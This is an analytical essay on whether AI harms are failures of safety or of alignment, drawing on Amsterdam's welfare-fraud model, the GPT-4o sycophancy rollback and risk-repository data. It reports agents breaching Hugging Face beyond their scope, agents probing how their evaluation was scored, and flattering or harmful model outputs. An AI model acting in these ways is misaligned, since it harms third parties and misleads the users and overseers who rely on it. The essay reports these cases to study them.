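Smart Check gave each new application a risk score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the team trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation. Investigators could then demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant might wait longer for money.

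The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, compares several measures of fairness for the original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
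| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, on which Dutch applicants fare worse. This results from arithmetic, not a programming error. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data were labelled as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, improving a model on one measure will make it worse on another. The labels were doubtful because they rested on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that labelling was subjective.

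Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. To reduce the gap, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and it did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, most of the bias against migrants disappeared.

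Then, in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model flagged more applications than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

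Smart Check is an imperfect example of a system that met its requirements and still did harm, because it also failed the city's own performance tests in the pilot. But it does show how little good intentions guarantee. The city had excluded sensitive data, tested for bias, consulted experts and published its plans, and the model seemed fair and useful until the city tried it on real applicants.

### A hazard list for welfare applications

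Khlaaf's method suits Smart Check well, though she doesn't discuss it. The operating domain might be new welfare applications in Amsterdam, under the current rules, where the score determines only whether an enforcement worker looks at the file. Reviews of people who already receive welfare and applications in any other city would fall outside it.

The domain should also describe the applicants, because they may differ from the people the model was trained on. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Problems were therefore common in the training data and probably much rarer among the people the model was used on. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains why the model flagged too many people at the 0.56 threshold, which the city could have fixed by raising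 the threshold. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

A short hazard list might look like this. The ratings are illustrative, and neither Khlaaf nor the city produced them.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Possible safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags people who have made no mistake | Critical, if many people lose time or money | Probable | On live applications, wrongful flags must stay below the caseworkers' own share |
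| Wrongful flags fall mainly on one group | Critical | Probable | The city checks every listed group, including parents, and stops if a gap exceeds a set limit |
| Applicants differ from the people in the training data | Major | Frequent | The city resets the threshold on live data before anyone acts on a score |
| Staff trust the score and stop thinking | Major | Unknown | A worker gives reasons that do not depend on the score before requesting bank records |

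The city's chosen definition of fairness doesn't cover the first row. A model that wrongly flags 17% of Dutch applicants and 17% of everyone else meets that definition, which requires the two rates to be equal but doesn't limit how high they can be. A hazard analysis would also require a limit.

The second row would have exposed a gap in the testing. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that correcting for nationality had widened the difference. Amsterdam later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Khlaaf's standard list of protected characteristics includes maternity, so assessors who used it would at least have had to consider whether to test for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model can also treat migrants and women fairly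 on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

As for the last row, the Algorithm Register describes three human steps before the city could refuse someone benefits. An enforcement worker checked the flag, another investigated, and a third person in a different department decided. The city also planned training and instructions to keep staff from trusting the model too much. Khlaaf would want to know what each person was there to do. She lists nine roles a "human in the loop" can play, from catching errors to being a "warm body", and warns that vagueness about the role can hide a risk.

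Some people objected to building Smart Check at all. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Khlaaf's definition of safety allows for this objection because it includes harm that comes from what a system is intended to do. But her tables can't settle the objection, because how many wrongful investigations are worth one correct one is a political question. An assessor who fills in "tolerable risk" is making that political choice on other people's behalf.

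Stopping the pilot did not remove the harm either, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists. System safety covers the people as well as the software, so the fair comparison is between running the welfare office with Smart Check and running it without. Whether Smart Check did what the city wanted is only part of that comparison.

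### What a model cannot see

In Amsterdam, assessors at least knew what people would use the system for, which is not true for most language models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, for most questions about misuse, one can't judge whether a model is safe without first specifying where and how someone will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached, which a colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all.

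Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media had about 50 times the effect of false ones.

They therefore think most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already stop phishing, whoever wrote the message. Companies can also review an account's past activity, since a pattern across hundreds of requests reveals more about a user's purpose than any single request does. They want decisions about releasing a model to draw on an estimate of marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond what people can already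 do with existing tools.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that intervening on the model sometimes makes sense and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor already make exceptions for outputs such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and expect it to apply less strongly to bias and accidents.

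AI agents have posed a more serious difficulty for the phishing argument since 2024. The argument depends on the model having information about only a fragment of the crime, but an agent that studies a victim's social media profile, writes the email, takes over the account and deletes the traces has information about nearly all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention such a chain of tasks as a capability that testers should watch for. Training such an agent to refuse could do more good than training a chatbot to refuse, at least until the criminal divides the work among several agents that each have information about only a fragment.

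### Obedience and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tradeoff between aligning AI and preventing its misuse, because a fraudster gains little from a model that ignores instructions. They write about AGI, which they define as hypothetical AI better than humans at practically all intellectual work, but suggest that the same tradeoff may exist on a smaller scale for current systems.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with an argument from the philosopher Simon Friederich. He defines a fully aligned AGI as one that tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is", so it will try to help them even if they want to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it gave due weight to the interests of every being that counts morally, the argument would fail. The tradeoff therefore doesn't follow from the definition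 of alignment, and one has to look at the techniques that people use.

Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and more truthful, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Representation engineering, which inserts patterns into a model's internal activity, can be used to make a model more honest, for instance, or less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which a model gives the ratings instead of people, could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

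How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but retraining it takes special permission from the company, and normally only the developers can change its internal activity. If a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with the skill can do all three. Developers can also misuse a model, or a government can force them to. So even if a model were aligned with all of humanity, someone with access could later realign it with his own aims.

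Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see several ways to reduce the danger of misalignment without adding to the danger of misuse:

- *An inclusive target.* The system gives weight to everyone's interests, not only its operators'.
- *Closed-ended goals.* A goal with limits in time and space, such as having fun tonight, gives a system less reason to seek power than "maximise pleasure" does.
- *Habits in place of plans.* A system that follows learned rules of thumb may be less inclined to pursue power than one that plans ahead.
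- *Robustness.* Researchers make a system's behaviour hold steady when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

The case for replacing plans with habits is weak, as they come close to admitting. They expect any real AGI to plan, since planning is so useful, and they think even a system that runs on habits might learn habits of seeking power. Closed-ended goals look more practical, and like Khlaaf's operating domain, they set limits in advance on what a system is for. Robustness may matter most for present harms. It would make the refusals that companies already train into their models harder to get round, though it doesn't teach a model to follow new instructions. But a perfectly robust system would also resist correction if someone had given it bad goals to begin with.

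Many of the rules and institutions that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour would reduce both dangers. Outside experts could assess a system before its release, courts could hold companies liable for harm, and companies could check who their customers are. More money for alignment research in general would not necessarily reduce both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the whole matter "necessarily speculative" and examined only a few techniques, so their argument is mainly a reason to check a method for misuse risk before funding it.

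### How well do the replies work?

A defender of alignment can say that Khlaaf criticizes a weak version of the concept. The social judiciousness that Jha and colleagues describe already covers harm to third parties, as does "harmless" in "helpful, honest and harmless". Other drivers' wish not to crash is surely a human value. Khlaaf's rule about changing lanes is written as a requirement, and an alignment researcher could adopt it.

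This objection to her definitions succeeds. Khlaaf goes too far when she denies that alignment is part of safety, because a car that ignored its instructions would also be a hazard. But her practical point holds. Amsterdam valued the interests of third parties and changed the model for their sake. Nobody at city hall wanted it to flag women more often than men, yet it did. Under a broad definition of alignment, that outcome counts as a failure, but someone still has to search for the hazard, measure it and decide when to switch the system off.

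Another reply is that procedure alone cannot make an unreliable system safe. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for cars. If the standard had never existed, the rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe. The commenter adds that using the rod without any standard would be foolish, because nobody would have good reason to trust it.

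The register entry for Smart Check supports this reply. It lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an ethical guide and other risk analyses. It also contains two claims, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and that it judges applications better than staff do. The pilot supported neither claim, but both were still in the entry when it was last updated in September 2025, two years after the system went out of use. The reply is therefore a good objection to treating completed forms as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to Khlaaf, whose procedure is supposed to end in a changed design or no deployment. Procedure can also make up for some unreliability. A mediocre scoring model does little harm if an alert caseworker discards its bad flags before anyone contacts the applicant.

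That defence depends on the model not working against the caseworker. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. An AI agent that pursues the wrong goal doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the system itself may work against its safeguards. A written operating domain would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, one of which had noted that the attack was out of scope. Limiting their access to other computers or aligning them better might have. For such agents, alignment in the narrow sense is itself a safety measure, though nobody should rely on it alone.

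The hardest objection for Khlaaf to answer is that operating limits are difficult to state for general-purpose models. She agrees that evaluating these models is intractable without such limits, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. This works when an organisation knows what it wants a system for. A city that buys a language model to summarise welfare files can define the task, test the summaries and forbid other uses. The model's developer can't do the same for millions of customers, some of whom will think of uses that nobody foresaw. It is even less able to do so for people who download a model and run it privately.

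Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects on different grounds, arguing that many proposals to regulate advanced AI fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building it safely. An operating domain describes a system in use, so it helps little if a model is dangerous during development or if someone steals it. The objection is right about these cases, and some of the safety work has to be done on the model itself, as Cullen says. A developer can still test for the most dangerous abilities, train refusals that hold under pressure, monitor accounts and state which uses it has assessed. A hospital that wanted to use the model for anything else would then know it had to do its own assessment.

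## Which harms that people face now are failures of alignment?

The dispute has so far been mostly about definitions and one city's welfare model, but a simple test can extend it to other harms that people face now. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if the AI system involved had done exactly what somebody wanted. If not, a failure of alignment with that person helps to explain the harm. Otherwise, better alignment with that person would not have prevented it, and a different remedy is needed.

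Whether a harm is a failure of alignment depends on whose wishes count. The test could be whether the system did what its user wanted, what its developer wanted, or what the people affected would accept. Those people may never have used the system, like a job applicant rejected by a company's software.

The table applies the test to six harms. Its entries are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

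| Would the harm remain if the system did exactly what... | ...its user wanted? | ...its developer wanted? | ...the people affected would accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters people and endorses bad decisions | Yes, for users who enjoy it | Mostly no | No |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes, if a person in crisis asks for it | No | No |
| AI agents break into other organisations' computers | No | No | No |
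| An image generator makes sexual pictures of a real person | Yes | No if the developer forbids them, otherwise yes | No |
| A program discriminates among applicants for jobs or credit | Yes if the employer or lender wants the biased criterion, otherwise no | Depends on what the developer means by "fair" | No, though applicants may disagree about what is fair |
| Companies hire fewer young people because AI does the work | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

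This test counts more harms as alignment failures than a narrower one would, because it includes those caused by incompetence as well as wrong aims. A system that did exactly what its user wanted would never make a mistake. The assistant in Christiano's example, who buys apples in the honest but mistaken belief that the boss likes them, fails this test but is aligned by Christiano's definition. For each "no" in the table, someone who uses the word in his narrow sense still has to ask whether the system was trying to do the right thing.

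"Wanted" is also ambiguous. It can mean what people ask for or enjoy at the time, or what they would endorse after thinking it over. The difference matters most for flattery. The table uses the first meaning for users.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much "sycophancy".

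As with GPT-3, OpenAI trained the model partly on ratings of its answers, which now came from several signals. For this update, it added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI had also made several other changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

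Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later described as the wrong decision.

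If the standard is what users wanted at the time, the update was well aligned with many of them. But no single answer would be right for all users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit every preference.

The update failed by the standard of what the developer wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI itself described steps to "realign" the model.

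Even so, this case is less clear than it looks, because OpenAI wanted a chatbot that did not flatter people but also wanted one that earned approval, which is why it used thumbs-up ratings in training. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions OpenAI gave the model before and after the withdrawal. He thought the differences between them could account for some of the flattery. If he was right, the model was partly following OpenAI's instructions.

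There is good evidence that sycophancy is common in AI models and affects people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when a question involved deception or illegal conduct. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

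A chatbot's advice can harm someone outside the conversation, who is easy to overlook. If a man quarrels with his sister and a chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong, he may be satisfied, but his sister doesn't get an apology. The user's wishes therefore can't be the only standard, even for a private chat. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do after one conversation, so their experiments don't show how people treat their relatives after months of such advice.

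The evidence is weaker for the most serious harm that people attribute to chatbots. Families have sued OpenAI and other companies over suicides and self-harm that they allege chatbots encouraged. A court would have to separate the chatbot's influence from illness and everything else in a person's life. When hundreds of millions of people use a product every week, some will harm themselves afterward even if the product had no effect. But a transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm would be evidence of a fault in the product, whether or not that encouragement caused the death.

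Alignment with the user's immediate wishes would not protect a person in crisis, who may ask for the most dangerous answer, but alignment with the developer's wishes probably would. OpenAI already tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before the April update, so there is little doubt about how it wanted them to respond. Better training would therefore help, ideally alongside measures outside the model, such as a way to reach a human counsellor.

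### Agents that went too far

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the strongest recent example for people who think alignment matters now. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, which had called the episode a "misalignment incident", found in an investigation published in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted this, so the harm disappears under every version of the test.

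Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during its own tests, some of them dating back to April. These disclosures are strong evidence that such break-ins happen, since a company has little to gain from admitting them, and outside investigators examined the Hugging Face case. Both companies were testing hacking skills at the time, so the disclosures are weak evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

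A rival explanation blames the people who designed the tests. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could communicate with each other and reach another company's computers, and at least one agent noted that its task was impossible. A company that trains software to break into computers, gives it an impossible task and leaves a way out to the internet should expect this kind of result. In this view, the failure was ordinary negligence, and calling it "misalignment" makes it sound more mysterious than it was.

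This reading fits an agent that mistakes a real company for a practice target, and Christiano would presumably classify that mistake with the apples example. But it doesn't explain the OpenAI agent that noted that the attack was outside its intended scope and carried on anyway. That agent had the relevant information, so ignorance was not its main problem, though what it "wanted" is unclear.

The two readings are also compatible, since either proper isolation or better-aligned agents would have prevented the break-in. The test in the table therefore can't identify poor isolation or misalignment as the sole cause. A safety engineer like Khlaaf would want both safeguards.

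Isolation is useful for policy because inspectors can check it, whereas they can't yet check an agent's motives with the same confidence. But isolation is only suitable for tests. A company that uses an agent to answer its email and pay its bills has to give it access to email and a bank account, and much then depends on whether the agent stays within its instructions. Agents in use are therefore a stronger reason for alignment research than the incidents that made the problem famous.

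### When the system does as it is told

Alignment explains much less about sexual images that people make of others without their consent. The user wants the image, so a generator that produces it is aligned with the user. If the developer forbids such images and users get around its safeguards, a model that reliably did what the developer wanted would have refused. If the developer permits them, or publishes a model that anyone can modify, the same harm occurs without any failure of alignment with the user or the developer.

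The evidence for this harm is strong, and we can explain how it happens without a theory of machines' goals. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of published lists of AI risks, describes how victims can lose job opportunities or become isolated even after everyone knows that an image is fake. The number of victims is harder to estimate because many people would rather not report such an image.

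Training models to refuse works better here than it does for phishing emails, because the image itself is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for sexual images of children. But training only helps with systems whose developers want them to refuse. For other systems, the remedy depends on whoever can make developers, websites or users stop.

Some biased decisions about jobs and credit are failures of alignment, and others are not. If an employer asks for software that marks down career breaks, as the imaginary ministry did, the software causes harm by doing what it was asked to do. Another employer may want the best candidates but buy a program trained on years of biased hiring decisions. That program isn't doing what its user wants, and correcting it would help both the employer and the applicants.

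The developer's wishes may not settle the matter, because "fair" can have conflicting meanings. Amsterdam's welfare model showed that equalising one measure of error between groups can leave another unequal. A developer who wants a fair program has to choose a measure, and someone will usually have grounds to object. Asking the rejected applicants what they would accept doesn't remove the conflict, since they may want different things.

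It is well established that software used to screen job and loan applicants can discriminate, but much less certain how many people have lost a job or a loan because of it. Rejected applicants seldom learn why, and they can't easily compare their treatment with that of others. A biased program may still be an improvement if it replaced a more biased manager, although it can repeat its mistake across far more applications.

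Job losses are the clearest example of a harm that failures of alignment do not explain. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI is putting people out of work across the economy, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is a reason for concern about young workers, but it is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because interest rates, past hiring booms and changes in particular industries can also affect who gets a first job.

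If AI is responsible for some of the gap, the systems may still be doing exactly what employers and developers want. Better alignment would make things worse for the young applicant, because a system that follows instructions reliably is a better substitute for a junior employee.

The table has "unclear" in the last column because it is hard to say what the people affected would accept. Young workers might accept automation if they received training or a share of the gains, but no software can offer them that. Customers are affected too, and might welcome the lower prices. Nor could any one system protect these workers by refusing tasks. If a program refused to draft a contract because a junior lawyer needed the work, the employer would buy a different one.

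### How typical are these cases?

Six hand-picked examples can't show what share of AI harm is a failure of alignment. Slattery and colleagues built a broader collection of 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, then coded each risk by its apparent cause and the kind of harm. Their March 2026 paper describes the collection's newest edition. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) had announced that edition the previous December, with nine new documents and about 200 more risks.

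Flattery and encouragement of self-harm can both fit the repository's category for overreliance and unsafe use, so the six harms fall into five of its 24 categories.

| Harm | Category in the repository | Share of all risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and encouragement of self-harm | Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 33% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 7% | 49% |
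| Sexual images | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 37% |
| Biased decisions on jobs and credit | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 4% | 44% |

These categories contain roughly a quarter of the listed risks. The rest include harms that the six cases don't represent, such as privacy breaches and environmental damage. The Hugging Face break-in, the largest agent incident so far, could also go under "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with one another. Only 7% of the documents mention that category, so most of them leave out one of the incident's more striking features, that the agents acted together.

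The coding by cause is more relevant to alignment. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to decisions or actions by AI systems and 38% to decisions or actions by people. The remaining fifth arise from the interaction between the two or have no clear source. They code 35% of the risks as intentional, meaning that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and another 35% as unintentional. The most common combination, at 18%, is a person intentionally causing harm with a system already in use. The next, at 14%, is an AI system already in use causing harm unintentionally.

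Much of the 42% has nothing to do with a system's aims, so it should not be read as the share of risks that alignment could prevent. For example, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail at their task, makes up 8% of all risks, slightly more than AI that pursues its own goals.

The coding also reflects the original wording of each risk. Slattery and colleagues give "choosing poor training data" as an example of a human cause and a system "inadvertently developing biases due to incomplete training data" as an example of an unintentional one. Both could describe the same hiring program. The wording therefore largely determines whether the program's bias counts as a human failing or a machine's, and whether anyone thinks of alignment as the remedy.

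The percentages have other weaknesses, most of which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how likely or severe the risks are, so a risk that appears often may be rare in practice. They left out documents about a single kind of risk or industry, which could make specialised subjects look less important. Documents can also repeat each other. Three of the 74 have the same lead author, Laura Weidinger, and cover much of the same material. The repository is useful for checking whether a policy has left out a risk, but its percentages are not a sound basis for dividing a budget.

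Reports of actual incidents show a different pattern. The MIT AI Risk Repository project also classifies reports that experts and members of the public submit to the AI Incident Database. About half of the reported incidents are intentional. More incidents involve malicious actors than any other type of risk, and the vast majority of these are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is to generate deepfake videos, which include many kinds of content besides sexual images.

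This imbalance has grown. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that people caused rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that they caused on purpose. Over the same period, the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of the reports. If the reports are representative, dishonest people using obedient systems are a growing part of the problem, and aligning systems with their users does nothing to prevent this. The data end before the agent break-ins of 2026, so they can't show whether such incidents have since become more common.

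The reports are probably not representative, because people submit them voluntarily and some harms are easier to report than others. A deepfake of a politician, which makes the news on a particular day, is easier to report than a graduate's failure to get interviews, even if AI is partly to blame for that failure. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* had no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, although 77% of the documents in the repository mention harms of this kind. It is more likely that the database misses structural harm than that experts worry too much about it, because structural harm seldom happens in a single incident.

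Language models classified the incidents in the tracker, so their accuracy matters too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with the answers two people agreed on after independently classifying ten incidents. The models were best at classifying the cause of an incident, and all eight matched the agreed answers more often than the two people had matched each other. This is mildly reassuring about the figures on intent, though ten incidents is a very small sample. Even the two people reached only what statisticians call "fair" agreement on the severity of harm, so it would be unwise to rely on the tracker to decide which harms are worst.

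Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose 50% year on year. The rise may reflect more harm, more people using AI, or more people knowing that they can report incidents to a database.

### The trouble with both definitions

The table and the two collections point to a dilemma for basing policy on alignment. If alignment means doing what the user or developer intends, it covers the harms from agents and some of the flattery, but misses most of the listed harms. It doesn't cover an image generator whose developer permits sexual images, an employer who wants a discriminatory criterion, or a company that replaces its trainees with AI. The repository category closest to this narrow sense, AI pursuing its own goals, contains 7% of the risks.

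A broader definition avoids this problem but doesn't help a regulator decide what to do. If a system is aligned only when the people affected would accept what it does, nearly every harm in the table is a failure of alignment, because few people accept being harmed. But these harms need different responses. A break-in by an agent calls for isolation and better training, a fake nude for its removal and perhaps a prosecution, and a discriminatory rejection for a fair procedure and a way to appeal. Calling all three "misaligned" adds nothing to what was already clear, that somebody has a justified complaint.

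The middle version of the test, which judges a system by what its developer wanted, is the best at telling the harms apart. However, it counts OpenAI's update as misaligned only because the company had written a rule against sycophancy. If OpenAI had deleted the rule, the same model would have counted as aligned while giving the same answers. A regulator who required only that companies build systems that match their own intentions would reward companies that set few requirements for their systems.

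A defender of the broad sense could reply that "health" is just as broad, and that health ministries manage well enough with a general aim and many specific diagnoses, such as a broken leg. This is a fair reply, and it suggests that a broad concept of alignment could be a reasonable aim for policy. But most of the useful work would then be finding out who did what and which change would have prevented the harm, and calling the harm a failure of alignment contributes little to that.

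### Which alignment work deserves public money?

Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest a narrower use for alignment in *Safeguarding the Safeguards*. They define alignment as acting the way the developer intended, which is the middle version of the test. They claim only that public bodies should back the part of the work that reduces accidents or misuse, not that alignment in this sense covers every harm.

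An agent that shares its developer's aims is less likely to do something that nobody intended. It is also more likely to refuse a user who wants help with something the developer forbids, such as building a biological weapon. Alignment with the developer can therefore protect people against misuse, even though alignment with the user may help to cause it, as the fake café reviews showed.

An early version of GPT-4 illustrates the difference. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release this version, which would have been dangerous because it was well aligned with its user.

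Alignment also makes products more useful. Companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it may only replace what they would have spent anyway. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore recommend work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it improves the product. They expect companies to neglect such work because competitors put pressure on them, society would bear much of the damage from a disaster, and usefulness is easier to measure than risk.

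OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 closely fits the last reason. The company could count how many users pressed the thumbs-up button but had no measure of sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on what it could measure.

Among their examples of suitable work are:

- training systems not to seek more power than they need;
- detecting when a system starts to behave in a new way;
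- deliberately creating misaligned systems in the laboratory to study how they fail.

The first two could have been relevant to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Honesty is also on their list, but they note that some honesty research makes products much more useful, so companies may fund that research themselves.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh also warn that alignment work can backfire. It may speed up the development of more dangerous systems, or give people false confidence in a system that has passed its tests. It may make a system safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it, but still too dangerous for everyone else. And if the developer has bad intentions, aligning a system with the developer makes matters worse. Still, they think governments and others can reduce these dangers enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall, for instance by having outside auditors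 assess how well a system is aligned.

Their proposal avoids much of the dilemma because it starts from the harm. An official who follows it asks whether a particular project would make a particular accident or kind of misuse less likely, and whether a company would have paid for it anyway. She doesn't have to decide whether alignment is important in general. She might fund research on keeping agents within their instructions and on refusals that users can't easily get round. Such refusals would help against sexual images as long as developers want to prevent them.

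This rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate both how much a project would reduce risk and how much it would improve the product. The paper's reviewers sometimes disagreed with its examples. The rule is meant for large-scale risks. An official could extend it to sexual images or flattery, but she would have to decide for herself how to weigh a risk to many individuals against a small chance of catastrophe.

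Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that structural harm is outside the scope of their paper, although they expect many of their points to apply to it too. It is hard to see how their main point would help with job losses. Alignment research that makes AI more useful to employers may speed up the replacement of junior staff, and research that only prevents accidents does little to change those workers' prospects. A government worried about young people's first jobs would do better to look at training, wages and income support.

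## Has concern about extinction drawn attention away from present harms?

A government has to notice that young people are losing their first jobs before it can pay for training or income support. Critics who hold the distraction hypothesis fear that officials will be too focused on the risk of extinction to notice.

Critics who say concern about extinction has drawn attention away from present harms seldom specify whose attention they mean. Newspaper readers may stop worrying about biased software, doctoral students may choose other subjects, foundations may turn down applications to study present harms, or parliamentary committees may run out of time to discuss them. These changes have different causes, so evidence about readers reveals little about foundations.

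Whether talk of extinction has reduced attention to present harms also depends on how much attention those harms would have received without it, which nobody can observe. Interest in almost every aspect of AI rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on present harms could have doubled since then and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. It could also have fallen for unrelated reasons. The most direct way around this problem is to run an experiment, and the main experiments so far have used members of the public as participants.

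### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

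- *Capability:* how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be capable of causing it?
- *Likelihood:* how likely is it to happen within ten years?
- *Impact:* how significant would it be if it happened?

The first study used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people's answers might combine how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second study. The third study used all three questions.

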